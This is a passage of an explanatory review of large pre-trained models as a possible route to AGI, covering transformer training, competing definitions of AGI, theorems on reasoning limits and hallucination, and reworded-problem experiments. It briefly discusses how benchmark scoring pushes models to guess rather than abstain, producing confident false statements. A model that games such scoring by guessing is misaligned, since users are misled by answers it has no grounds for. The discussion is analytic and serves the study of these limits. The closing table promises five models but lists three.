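# Large pre-trained models as a route to artificial general intelligence: reasoning failures, ethical risks and the dispute over scaling

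## Pre-trained models, general intelligence and the two objections

A large pre-trained model is a neural network that developers train on a very large, general body of data, usually text, and then adapt to many tasks. The best-known examples are large language models such as OpenAI's GPT series, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. They answer questions, write code, translate and summarise, and newer ones also carry out long jobs on a computer. Many researchers and companies see them as the most likely route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which in its loosest sense means AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks.

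Critics object that large pre-trained models reason badly when a problem takes several steps, and that their generality itself creates ethical risks, because one model's defects reappear in everything people build on it. Developers have mostly responded by scaling, which means increasing the size of the models, the amount of data or the amount of computation. Whether scaling can work depends partly on facts about the models and partly on what people mean by "scaling" and "AGI".

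### How developers make a model

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training is the process of setting these numbers. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters in 2019, and GPT-3 had 175 billion a year later. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion, and as of July 2026 it was the largest frontier model whose parameters anyone could download.

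Pre-training starts by cutting text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The network takes a sequence of tokens and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. After "I like to eat", it should give "bread" a much higher probability than "rocks". The error at each position is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The error is about 3.0 if p is 0.05 and about 0.7 if p is 0.5. An algorithm then shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the average error, and repeats this over the whole collection of text. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer is always the next token, so developers can use almost as much text as they can collect. Some Chinese scientists call the approach "big data, small task". *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025),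 a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, explains that the data run to trillions of tokens, while the task is only to predict the next word.

Nearly all current language models use a network design that Google engineers published in 2017, the transformer. It consists of a fixed number of layers, and each layer processes all the tokens of the input in parallel. The central operation is attention, which lets the network bring information from one part of the text to another. For each token i, the layer compares a vector qᵢ with a vector kⱼ for every token j up to that point, and turns the comparisons into weights:

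wᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d)

Here d is the length of the vectors. The weights add up to one, and the layer blends information from the tokens in those proportions. Designs vary, and in Kimi K3 only a quarter of the layers use attention over the whole text. The others use a method that needs less computation and carries a running summary from token to token. In either design, the number of layers does not increase for harder questions, which matters a good deal for reasoning.

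A pre-trained network only continues text, so if it is given a question, it may well add more questions instead of answering. To turn it into an assistant, developers post-train it, starting with examples of good answers. They then ask people to rank alternative answers and train a second network, the reward model, to predict those rankings. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its answers are predicted to rank higher. OpenAI demonstrated InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained this way, in 2022 and released ChatGPT at the end of that year.

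A language model can write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it gives its final answer. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1-preview (September 2024) and DeepSeek's R1 (January 2025), are produced in a later step by reinforcement learning that rewards long chains of thought when they end in a correct result. The method suits mathematics and programming in particular, because software can check the result. Finally, developers surround the model with a harness, which is software that supplies instructions, memory and tools such as a web browser or a calculator. A model that uses such tools over many steps is called an agent.

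### One word problem, from prompt to answer

Suppose a user types, "A library shelf holds 48 books. Readers borrow a third of them and later bring back 5. How many books are on the shelf?" Finding the answer takes three operations. A third of 48 is 16, 48 minus 16 is 32, and 32 plus 5 is 37.

This is multi-step reasoning in the sense used here, because later inferences use the results of earlier ones. That dependence makes it difficult. Three unrelated sums also take three operations, but each can be solved without the others, and a mistake in one doesn't affect the rest.

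A model without a chain of thought has to produce "37" immediately after the question. The harness splits the question into tokens, which pass through the layers once to produce a probability for each possible next token. If the network works the problem out, it has to do all three operations in that single pass, computing the 16 in an early enough layer for a later one to subtract it. But it could also produce 37 because the problem or a near copy was in the training data (contamination), or because it picked up a rough pattern that happens to fit numbers of this size. The answer alone is not enough to tell which of these happened.

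With a chain of thought, the model writes out its intermediate steps, such as that a third of 48 is 16. Each token requires another full pass through all the layers, with the whole text so far as input, so attention can retrieve the 16 when the model reaches the subtraction. The text thus serves as working memory, and a problem with ten steps can have ten steps' worth of computation. However, errors also stay in the text. A model that writes 14 instead of 16 and makes no further mistakes will end at 39 unless it goes back and corrects itself, which reasoning models do more readily than their predecessors.

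In the simplest reinforcement learning scheme, the model attempts the library problem many times, and each attempt scores one point if it ends in 37 and zero otherwise. Because only the final answer is scored, an attempt that takes a third of 48 to be 15, and then 48 less 15 to be 32, still earns the full point, since the two mistakes cancel. One remedy is to reward the steps as well. For a 2023 paper, OpenAI collected 800,000 human judgements on individual steps in 75,000 written solutions. That is expensive, and DeepSeek trained R1 with a simple reward on outcomes.

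Developers can also use more computation when a model answers, which is called test-time compute. The model may write a longer chain, or it may write twenty chains, in which case the harness takes the answer that most of them reach. On problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition, reasoning models have cost between 10 and 74 times as much to run as models without this training.

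Giving the model a calculator changes the problem again. The model writes the expression 48 − 48/3 + 5, the calculator evaluates it, and the surrounding software puts the result back into the text. Hannas and colleagues note that some persistent weaknesses, including basic mathematics, appear correctable by outside programs of this sort. The user gets the right number, but the model only has to translate a sentence into arithmetic. That difference matters in judging whether language models reason, even if someone who wants a useful product can ignore it.

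### What counts as AGI

In September 2026 OpenAI suggested that AGI might have arrived, or be close, with its new model GPT-6 Astra. Musser replied in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the meaning of the term has shifted, and that by some older definitions AGI arrived several years ago, while by others current systems still lack essential abilities.

The most common definitions compare the machine with people. Feng, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Are We From AGI*, use the term for a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. This leaves open which human (an average adult or a specialist) and which tasks, and both choices matter a good deal. Hannas and colleagues, who call the same idea "general artificial intelligence", define it more specifically as AI that replicates or exceeds most human cognitive skills over a wide range of tasks. Their examples include planning,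 reasoning, creativity, the transfer of skills and continual learning.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, focuses on the word "general" in artificial general intelligence. In a 2023 essay, he and Peter Norvig of Stanford University declared that AGI was already here because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Musser reports that Agüera y Arcas treats generality as separate from level of intelligence: a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were barely articulate but general. He considers predicting the next word a special kind of narrow task, since doing it well takes grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world, and a system that can do it will accept an open-ended range of requests.

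Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, an early user of the term, told Musser that a truly intelligent machine should not have to take in the whole internet or use vast computing power to answer the simplest query. In his view, it would be more compact than a person, would have read far less, and would learn and reason better.

The same system can therefore meet one definition of AGI and fail another. An early language model that could attempt a poem, a translation and a tax question, all of them poorly, was AGI for Agüera y Arcas but not for Feng and colleagues. Astra easily passes the test of generality but fails Bach's test, whatever its scores, because its makers trained it on an enormous body of text. Hannas and colleagues also count continual learning among the marks of general intelligence, and they list a related deficit of language models: developers cannot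 easily add knowledge beyond what fits in the prompt without retraining the base model. A model could match professionals on most examinations and still not meet that criterion.

How much the critics' case matters also depends on the definition of AGI. For Agüera y Arcas, weak reasoning lowers the quality of a system that is already general. But if AGI has to equal people at most tasks, and most demanding tasks take several dependent steps, weak reasoning disqualifies a system. The comparison with people is the more useful standard for judging the objections, since both the critics and the developers have mostly argued in those terms.

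### The two objections

Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, is probably the best-known advocate of the view that language models cannot reason their way to general intelligence. Shen Xiangyang, a former executive vice president of Microsoft, summed up Marcus's position in 2024 as the claim that the current technical route will not bring real intelligence, however ChatGPT develops. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Marcus's 2023 paper with Doug Lenat, compares the models with Cyc, Lenat's long-running project to write down common-sense knowledge as explicit logical rules. Hannas and colleagues cite its complaints that the models handle ambiguity badly, do not unlearn a belief when new information contradicts it, and cannot weigh arguments for and against a decision. These failings also lead Marcus to distrust the models. He argued in *The Guardian* in 2024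 that they are opaque and that people will never fully control them.

In April 2024, Zheng Qinghua, then president of Tongji University in Shanghai, summarized the technical objection by naming four major flaws in large models. He said that they consume too much data and computing power; that they are prone to catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material damages what they learned before; that their logical reasoning is weak; and that they do not detect their own errors or identify the causes.

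*Large AI Models and Their Applications* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes almost the same four points and explains the mechanisms. Forgetting happens, for example, when a developer trains a general model further on one industry's documents, which improves it in that field but may make it worse at everything else. Reasoning is weak, they write, because a large model is a black box that cannot "divide and conquer", that is, break a problem into parts and solve them in turn. They add that larger models have done worse than smaller ones on some tasks, so size does not cure every fault. Much of this argument predates reasoning models, since the journal received the paper in August 2024, a month before o1-preview appeared. The chain of thought in the library example does divide a problem into parts, so the claim that these systems cannot do this at all is no longer tenable. The claim that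 they do it unreliably, and cannot tell when they have gone wrong, is harder to dismiss, and experiments can test it.

Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell gave the ethical objection its most famous form in 2021, in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They argued that ever larger language models harm the environment, are expensive, absorb biases from collections of text too large for anyone to inspect, and can deceive readers because fluent text seems to come from a mind that understands it. They describe a language model as "stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how such forms combine, without reference to meaning. Google had asked Gebru, who then co-led its AI ethics team, to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names from it, and the dispute ended with her departure from the company in December 2020.

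The parrot image also became a slogan for the reasoning objection, although the paper was mainly about harm. The journalist Kelsey Piper has objected that the image fits only pre-training, and that modern models also go through training that favours accurate answers and following instructions. Her point weakens the description of models as mere predictors of text, but it does much less to answer the worry about bias, because post-training works on a network that has already learned from the text.

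*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), by Rishi Bommasani and many colleagues at Stanford University, warns that when many applications adapt one base model, all of them inherit its defects. A biased program for sorting job applications does harm in one place, and an employer can replace it, but if a recruitment tool, a credit check and a court's risk assessment all use the same model, one distortion in its training affects all three. Bi and colleagues use these same fields as their examples of algorithmic bias. They also raise privacy concerns, since training data may contain personal or medical information and users often do not know whether a service keeps what they type. On this view, the risk grows with the models' generality, which is also what makes them candidates for AGI. A more capable model spreads its faults more widely, even if it has fewer of them, because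 more people adopt it for more purposes.

### Three claims about scaling

People who say that scaling will, or will not, lead to AGI may have any of three claims in mind.

The pre-training claim is that a larger network, more text and more computation for next-token prediction are enough for general intelligence, with light adaptation at the end. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural networks, has come close to this view. Hannas and colleagues report that he considers predicting the next symbol well to be reasoning already, and that he credits Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, with the intuition that scale will solve some of the models' problems. His position is weaker than the full claim, which would require scale to solve all of them.

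The combined claim is that scaling pre-training, reinforcement learning and test-time compute together is enough to reach artificial general intelligence. It is now the more relevant of the two claims because, according to Tsinghua University's *Researchers empower LLMs with logical reasoning*, research is gradually shifting from pre-training driven by scaling laws (the regular relations between model size, data, computation and error) to post-training for reasoning.

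The component claim, the most modest, is that AGI will contain such models along with other things that scaling does not supply. Zhang Yaqin, a former president of Baidu, wants to combine large generative models with first principles of the physical world and explicit stores of knowledge. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* mentions routes to AGI in which large statistical models may be only one part.

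The claim that pre-training alone can lead to AGI is easily confused with the claim that pre-training combined with newer training methods can. Hannas and colleagues describe a camp of experts who expect AGI from new versions of language models, and they give both o1 and Meta's Llama as examples. At the time, o1 was a reasoning model and Llama was not, so a person could believe in one route and reject the other. Objections can also apply more to one claim than to the other. Zhu Songchun, who founded the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, said in 2023 that continuing to expand the parameters of existing large models cannot achieve general intelligence, and compared it to climbing Everest to reach the moon. Taken literally, this denies only the first claim. He also complained that the models have no cognitive architecture and lack causal reasoning, which would count against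 the second claim too if it is true of models with the newer training. Bi and colleagues cite a forecast that high-quality text would run out by 2026. A shortage of text would hurt pre-training most, because reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers can continue to produce its own training material.

The claims also differ in what could prove them wrong. The claim that scaling suffices concerns systems that do not exist yet. A system that met an agreed definition of AGI would confirm it, but failures by today's models do not refute it, because a defender can reply that a larger model could succeed. A proof that further scaling will not remove a limit can answer that reply, as can measurements showing that performance levels off well short of AGI as scale increases.

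Mathematical work on transformers tries to provide the proof. A theorem about what a fixed stack of layers can compute in one pass is relevant to the pre-training claim, at least when the model has to answer immediately. It is relevant to the combined claim only if the limit still holds when the model can write intermediate steps. In either case, it doesn't refute the component claim, because the rest of the system may compensate for the model's limits.

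Experiments that reword or lengthen problems show how a particular model fails. If that model has had no reinforcement learning for reasoning, its failures are no evidence about what such training can do. A single failure is also weak evidence about scaling unless researchers repeat the test on larger and smaller models and find that size makes no difference.

Benchmark scores track changes across successive models but do not isolate their causes. Between releases, a company may enlarge the network, improve the data, add reinforcement learning, allow longer chains of thought and rewrite the harness. A rising score is therefore consistent with the combined claim but does not separately support the pre-training claim. To distinguish the two, researchers have to vary one of these factors while holding the others constant. Testing the component claim requires comparing the same model with and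 without tools, memory or a second system. This claim is also the hardest of the three to refute, because almost the only result that would contradict it is AGI built without a language model.

Tests for bias, leaks of private data, persuasion and misuse are relevant to the ethical objection, as is the record of harm in actual use. They are not evidence for or against any of the three claims, since a system could be both generally intelligent and dangerous. It again matters which ingredient is increased. More text may bring in more of the biases that Bender and her colleagues described, while more post-training may suppress them in the answers. Surveys record what researchers and forecasters expect, and how much they count as evidence depends on how well the same people have predicted earlier progress.

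## Mathematical results on multi-step computation and error

Because a transformer has a fixed number of layers, it can carry out only a limited number of dependent steps in one pass. Computer scientists have proved theorems about this limit by comparing transformers with circuits, an older model of computation whose limits they understand fairly well.

A circuit is a network of gates, each of which takes in bits (zeros and ones) and outputs a single bit. Its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, which is the number of operations that must happen one after another. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that can be solved by circuits whose depth stays constant as the input grows and whose number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The gates may be AND, OR, NOT or threshold gates, where a threshold gate outputs 1 if at least k of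 its inputs are 1. These circuits can count, multiply and add long lists of numbers.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer answering in one pass can solve only problems in TC⁰. A constant-depth threshold circuit can compute each layer, and stacking a fixed number of these circuits gives another circuit of constant depth. The main assumption is that the numbers inside the network have about log n bits for an input of n tokens, which is enough to give every position its own number (20 bits for a million tokens). Real models use 16 or 32 bits regardless of input length, which is more restrictive for long enough inputs. Greater precision would not help much, since *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) extends the bound to levels of precision far beyond practical use.

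It follows that such a transformer cannot reliably solve a large enough system of linear equations or decide whether a large enough set of logical rules is consistent. This assumes that TC⁰ is smaller than the classes these problems belong to, which most specialists believe but nobody has proved. Merrill and Sabharwal also speculated that the limit comes from parallel processing, which makes it possible to train transformers on a massive scale, and that any design equally easy to train in parallel will therefore have similar limits.

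### Five objects and a long series of swaps

A shallow circuit can handle some long chains of steps. If the readers in the library example borrowed and returned books a thousand times, the number left on the shelf would still be a single sum, which a circuit of constant depth can compute because the order of the additions doesn't matter.

The order does matter for rearrangements. Swapping positions 1 and 2 in the row ABCDE gives BACDE. Swapping 2 and 5 then gives BECDA, swapping 1 and 2 again gives EBCDA, and swapping 3 and 4 gives EBDCA. A transformer answering in one pass does not need a separate layer for each swap, because it can merge neighbouring swaps. The first two together turn ABCDE into BECDA, and the last two together exchange positions 1 and 2 as well as 3 and 4. A second round of merging combines these two rearrangements into the answer. Four swaps therefore take two rounds,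 and a thousand take ten, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The number of rounds grows slowly as swaps are added, while the number of layers stays the same.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, showed that no transformer of fixed depth can track five objects through arbitrarily many rearrangements in one pass, provided that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, the class of problems solvable by circuits whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length. With three objects, a circuit of constant depth is enough. The five-object problem matters because every other problem in NC¹, such as evaluating a long logical formula, can be expressed as a series of rearrangements of five objects.

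"Arbitrarily many" is an important qualification, because a fixed number of layers can still track a limited number of rearrangements. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, designed transformers that track n rearrangements with 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers, where the brackets mean rounding up, so 32 layers are enough for 64 rearrangements and 80 layers for about 262,000. (The paper gives 107 and 440,000 because it leaves out the rounding.) They also showed that 32 layers can determine whether a path connects two points in a network of 128 points, a simple model of following a chain of logical implications. However, for a network of n points, that design requires n³ blank tokens in the prompt, or about two million for 128 points.

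If the model writes down the order after each swap, it can produce EBCDA using only the previous order in the text, BECDA, and the next swap in the question. Every later step is the same small task, which a shallow network can do. A thousand swaps take a thousand of these steps and about five thousand letters, but the depth of the network no longer limits how many swaps the model can track.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, showed that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by writing one token for each of the machine's steps. If the chain of thought can grow in proportion to the length of the input, the model can imitate any finite automaton, a device that reads its input once and keeps track of a limited number of states. The row of five objects is one such automaton, with 120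 states. If the chain can grow as any fixed power of the input's length, the model can solve exactly the problems in P, which computer scientists usually treat as those a computer can solve efficiently. The proofs use a slightly idealised form of attention and a small change to the way each layer reads its input. Li and colleagues reached a similar result by having the model evaluate a circuit and write the output of one gate per token.

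A very short chain does not extend what the model can compute. Suppose the model may write only about log₂ n tokens, which is about ten for a thousand swaps. If each token is a zero or a one, there are only about a thousand possible chains, and Li and colleagues explain that a constant-depth circuit could check all of them in parallel and pick the consistent one. A chain whose length is a fixed power of n can be very long. A method that takes n³ steps needs a billion tokens for an input of length one thousand, and Merrill and Sabharwal concede that so many passes through a large model are probably out of reach in practice.

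The overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) confirms this division. Essentially all known results for immediate answers stay within TC⁰, while sufficiently long chains of thought go beyond it. The TC⁰ limit therefore does not apply to reasoning models that combine pre-training, reinforcement learning and test-time compute, because they write thousands of intermediate tokens. If anything, the theorems give a reason why that combination might work where a larger network without a chain of thought would not.

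### What training finds

All the positive results above show that there are parameters with which a transformer solves the problem. The mathematicians chose those parameters by hand. Training has to find them by making small adjustments based on examples, and the theorems don't guarantee that it will.

Li and colleagues tested this by training small transformers from scratch on the five-object problem. Without a chain of thought, accuracy stayed mostly near 20%, the rate expected from guessing one of five numbers. With a chain, even shallow models learned the task. To test whether the chain helped only by supplying more correct answers to learn from, the researchers also trained models to output the partial results without being able to read them back. These models did better than those trained on the final answer alone, but worse than those with a real chain of thought. The researchers scored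 the chain by giving the model the correct steps so far and measuring how likely it was to predict every next token correctly. This is slightly stricter than checking the final answer, since a model can occasionally reach the right answer through a faulty chain.

Merrill and Sabharwal also trained models for their 2025 paper, on 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 rearrangements. They recorded how many rearrangements the best model of each size could track with at least 95% accuracy, and the results fitted the formula

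d = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8

where d is the number of layers and n the number of rearrangements. About five extra layers therefore double the length that a model can handle. Width, the number of values the network stores for each token, was much less useful. At six layers, doubling the width from 512 to 1,024 raised the fitted length only from about 23 rearrangements to about 30. A company can add parameters in either direction, so the parameter count of a model indicates little about how many dependent steps it can take in one pass.

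Successful training does not always produce the same solution. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained and fine-tuned language models on rearrangements and then examined their internal computation. Some models had learned the merging method described above. Others first determined whether the total number of swaps was even or odd, which rules out half of the possible orders, and then used merging to choose among the rest. This second method tended to be less reliable on long series. The study found no model that worked through the swaps one by one from layer to layer. Which of the two methods a model learned was largely a matter of chance, although a suitable preliminary exercise could push it towards one or the other. Two models with the same design and similar scores on short problems can therefore differ on long ones, and no theorem about the design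 will predict which is better.

### Combining two facts

The circuit results concern long chains. Another line of work studies the shortest possible chain, which links two facts, and how many such facts a network can handle at once. If a prompt lists the mothers of many people and then the professions of those mothers, the question "What is the profession of John's mother?" requires function composition. The answer is f(g(x)), where x is John, g gives a person's mother and f gives her profession. Experimenters call these two-hop questions.

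Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou proved in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) that a single transformer layer cannot reliably answer questions such as "What is the profession of John's mother?" when the lists of mothers and professions are long enough. They imagined that Grace has the list of mothers, Faye has the list of professions, and Xavier has to give the answer. Grace and Faye can each send Xavier a message, but they cannot talk to each other. Grace can tell Xavier that John's mother is Helen. Faye doesn't know that the question is about Helen, so she has to describe her entire list. With n people and n possible professions, that takes n log₂ n bits.

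Attention limits the size of Faye's message. Each layer has several attention heads, which compute weighted averages in parallel. Because a weighted average is a sum, the tokens of her list contribute only one total per head. With H heads of dimension d and p bits per number, her message is H(d + 1)p bits long. If this is less than n log₂ n, at least two different lists produce the same message, and Xavier will be wrong about one of them for some question. The probability of error, over random lists and questions, is at least R / (3n log₂ n), where R is the number of bits by which the message falls short of n log₂ n.

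A layer with 96 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number has a message of about 198,000 bits, so the theorem takes effect when the list has more than about 14,400 people. At 20,000 people, it guarantees an error rate of at least about 10%. Few users work with lists this long. The theorem also applies only to a network with one layer, and Peng and colleagues state that the proof does not hold for several layers. Their argument also rules out a one-layer network answering "Where was Einstein born?" from a long list if the answer has to appear at the final token, since that token does not contain the name. Any practical model can do this, because one layer can bring the name to the last token and another can look it up.

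They also proved that a single layer using a chain of thought to apply functions repeatedly needs a number of steps that grows at least in proportion to √(n/Hdp). This is consistent with the results on chains of thought, which allow the chain to grow with the input.

*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) used new mathematics to extend the proof to several layers. It showed that a transformer with L layers cannot compose L functions in sequence unless its width grows as a power of the prompt's length. A small transformer can do it with one more layer, or with only one layer if it writes L intermediate steps. The proof relies on no unproven conjecture, which makes it the most secure proof that a chain of thought lets a transformer compute more. The theorem is numerically very weak, however, because it applies only when Hdp is at most n raised to the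 power 2⁻⁴ᴸ, which is n^(1/256) for two layers. Even if Hdp were only 2, the prompt would need 2²⁵⁶ tokens, a number with 78 digits. The result concerns how difficulty grows with depth, and it cannot explain why any existing model fails on a prompt of ordinary length.

The proof also assumes that a token can use only information from earlier tokens. According to *Indexing* (2026), transformers without that restriction can compose k functions with a number of layers that grows only as log k, and nobody has yet found a bound for transformers with several layers and unlimited precision. *Indexing* gives a bound for some other designs, including recurrent networks and state-space models, which carry a summary from token to token, as most of Kimi K3's layers do.

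### Why some error may be unavoidable

A model may also make false statements on tasks that require no long computation. These hallucinations include invented book titles and court cases. Some researchers argue that no amount of training can remove them entirely.

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, use computability theory, the study of what computer programs can and cannot do. They define a hallucination as any output that differs from that of a computable "ground truth" function. Their proof uses diagonalisation, a method for constructing an object that differs from every item on a list. They list all possible language models as h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on, and all possible prompts as s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on. They then define the ground truth so that the correct answer to s₁ differs from h₁'s answer, the correct answer to s₂ differs from the answers of h₁ and h₂, and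 so on. Each model hₙ therefore gives a wrong answer to sₙ and every later prompt, whatever its design or training data.

The argument is valid, but the "truth" it uses is defined only so that the models get it wrong. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves a slightly stronger version of the theorem, then argues that it need not worry anyone in practice, because a model can be wrong on infinitely many prompts and still almost never give a user a wrong answer. If all the errors occurred on prompts longer than a million pages, for example, nobody would ever see one. Xu and colleagues extend their conclusion to real systems, arguing that the formal world is part of the real one. This establishes that no model can answer every conceivable question correctly, which is also true of people, but it does not give an error rate for medical or legal questions.

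*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives a statistical argument that is closer to ordinary use. It concerns facts that follow no pattern, such as the birthdays of obscure people, and models that are calibrated, meaning that their probabilities match the frequencies in the text. Roughly, the paper shows that such a model's hallucination rate on these facts is at least the share of them that appears only once in the training data. The argument relies on the Good–Turing estimate, a classic result in statistics, which says that the share of facts that appear exactly once is a good estimate of the probability that the next fact will be new. A model that has learned the style of biographies will also produce plausible birthdays for people whose birthdays are not in the data, and most of these will be wrong. More text helps with a fact only if it repeats that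 fact, and every new document also brings in new facts that appear once.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, generalised this by comparing writing true statements with the simpler task of sorting statements into true and false. A model that wrote only true statements could also do the sorting, because one could check which statements it assigned a high probability. So if a model cannot learn to tell true from false from its data, it will also write false statements. This argument concerns pre-training, and the paper attributes the survival of hallucinations after post-training to the way people grade models.

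Suppose a model's best answer to a question has a 20% chance of being right. If a test awards one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know", a guess is worth 0.2 points on average. Over a hundred such questions, a model that always guesses will score about 20 and make about 80 false statements, while a model that always abstains will score zero. If the test also deducts one point for each wrong answer, a guess is worth 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points on average, so abstaining is better. With a penalty of k points, guessing is better only if the chance of being right is above k/(1 + k), which is 50% for a penalty of one point and 75% for three. If the penalty is below a quarter of a point, a guess with a 20% chance of being right still scores higher on average than abstaining.

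*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists several of the most widely cited tests that give no credit for uncertainty, including GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and SWE-bench, which tests software repair. Reinforcement learning that scores only the final answer has the same fault. Kalai and colleagues want the organisers of the leading benchmarks to change their scoring. They doubt that more hallucination tests would do much while the main rankings still reward guessing. Unlike the theorem of Xu and colleagues, their diagnosis concerns something people can change.

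A model can avoid the errors that all these arguments predict by declining to answer. A program that contains a table of checked answers and responds "I don't know" to everything else will never state a falsehood. The diagonal argument does not apply to it as long as "I don't know" does not count as an error, and the statistical argument does not apply because the program does not imitate the frequencies of its training text. However, the program leaves many questions unanswered. The theorems therefore show that a model cannot both answer every question and be free of error, which is a weaker conclusion than the papers' titles suggest.

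A model can also retrieve documents before answering. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes from the work of Xu and colleagues that retrieval and human checks are indispensable, since a model cannot fully correct itself. Their theorem still applies with retrieval, because a model combined with a fixed database is still a computer program and so belongs on the list. Retrieval is much more useful against the statistical bound, because a birthday that appeared once in the training data, or never, may well be in a reference work, and then the model only has to copy it.

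### Whether learning human-like cognition is intractable

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) present a far more ambitious theorem in *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science*. They claim it shows that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". In their view, any systems that companies build in the near future are "at best decoys", and people who mistake them for real minds will form a distorted picture of their own minds.

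Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer who can draw as many examples of human behaviour as she likes and has to produce a program that behaves like a person. In each situation some behaviours are appropriate, and the program only has to choose an appropriate one slightly more often than a random choice would. The proof shows that anyone who could always produce such a program in a reasonable time could also solve a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which is to decide whether some short program fits a set of data perfectly or no short program does better than chance. Complexity theorists have shown that Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable under standard assumptions, so the engineer's task must be intractable too.

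The dispute is about which data the engineer has to deal with. Perfect-vs-Chance is hard because the data can be anything, including data constructed to hide its pattern. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024) objects that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about the distribution of situations and behaviours. Human behaviour is highly regular, and a method may learn it easily while failing on other data. Repairing the proof would require defining "human-like" precisely enough to show that human data contain the hard cases. It would also require accounting for each learning method's inductive bias, its tendency to find some patterns more readily than others.

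A report by Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch website on language studies, on a talk by van Rooij describes the theorem as holding "without additional assumptions on the class of models". But every successful learning method makes such assumptions, and people who design neural networks choose them deliberately. The theorem also counts a small advantage over chance as success, which weakens van Rooij and colleagues' conclusion. If human conversation were as hard to learn as the worst case, even that advantage should be out of reach for long inputs, yet language models have had a large one for years. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that the difficulty begins at some greater length or complexity, but then the theorem no longer shows that present systems are decoys. It rules out a method that can learn every possible kind of behaviour, which developers of AGI do not need.

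### Worst cases and ordinary tasks

Nearly all these theorems show that every system of a certain kind fails on at least one input. They do not establish how common such inputs are, and most do not establish how long an input must be to cause failure. Peng and colleagues cite a proof from 2020 that transformers cannot determine whether a phrase contains an even number of negations. This limit turned out to matter only for unrealistically long inputs, and other researchers found transformers that did the job reliably for all practical purposes. After decades of work on the kinds of instances that occur in practice, software can also solve very large instances of some logic problems that are intractable in the worst case. But Peng and colleagues add that difficulties often begin at quite modest sizes, and give examples of language models failing to combine facts from short prompts.

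The theorems rarely explain such failures. An impossibility proof holds even for ideal parameters, which training may never find, so it sets an upper limit on what a design could do. Trained models usually fall well short of that limit. By the formula in the 2025 paper, 80 layers are enough to track five objects through more than 200,000 rearrangements in a single pass. If an 80-layer model loses track after 20 rearrangements, the limit on its depth is not the cause, and better training might correct the fault without any change to the design.

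## Experiments that reword problems or combine known facts

Researchers find out where trained models go wrong by writing problems that isolate one difficulty and counting the wrong answers. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys these experiments and divides the failures into three types. Fundamental failures come from the design or training of language models in general and affect many kinds of task. Application-specific limitations are weaknesses in one domain, such as working out what another person believes. Robustness problems appear when a model that seemed to perform well gives different answers after a small change to the question that doesn't affect its logic.

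The types of failure overlap. For instance, language models tend to give too much weight to whatever comes early in a prompt, which Song and colleagues count as a fundamental failure that also shows up as a lack of robustness. Calling a failure "fundamental" is a claim about its cause, and a list of wrong answers isn't enough to support it. If a weakness comes from the design, larger or differently trained models with the same design should have it too. Many of the studies in the survey tested models from 2023 and 2024, so later results are important.

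### New names and numbers in old problems

GSM8K is a collection of more than 8,000 school word problems that need only basic arithmetic. By 2024 the best models solved about 95% of its test questions, but these had been public since 2021, and the models might have seen them in training. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 of the questions into templates with variable names and numbers. In a template for the library problem, the number of books would vary but stay divisible by three, and the number returned would vary too. The researchers generated 50 versions of each template, arranged them as 50 tests of 100 questions, and gave these to 25 models. The prompt included eight solved problems and an instruction to work step by step. The researchers also wrote versions with extra conditions and versions with an irrelevant statement.

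Accuracy in per cent for five of the models:

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92.0 | 88.3 | 63.4 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
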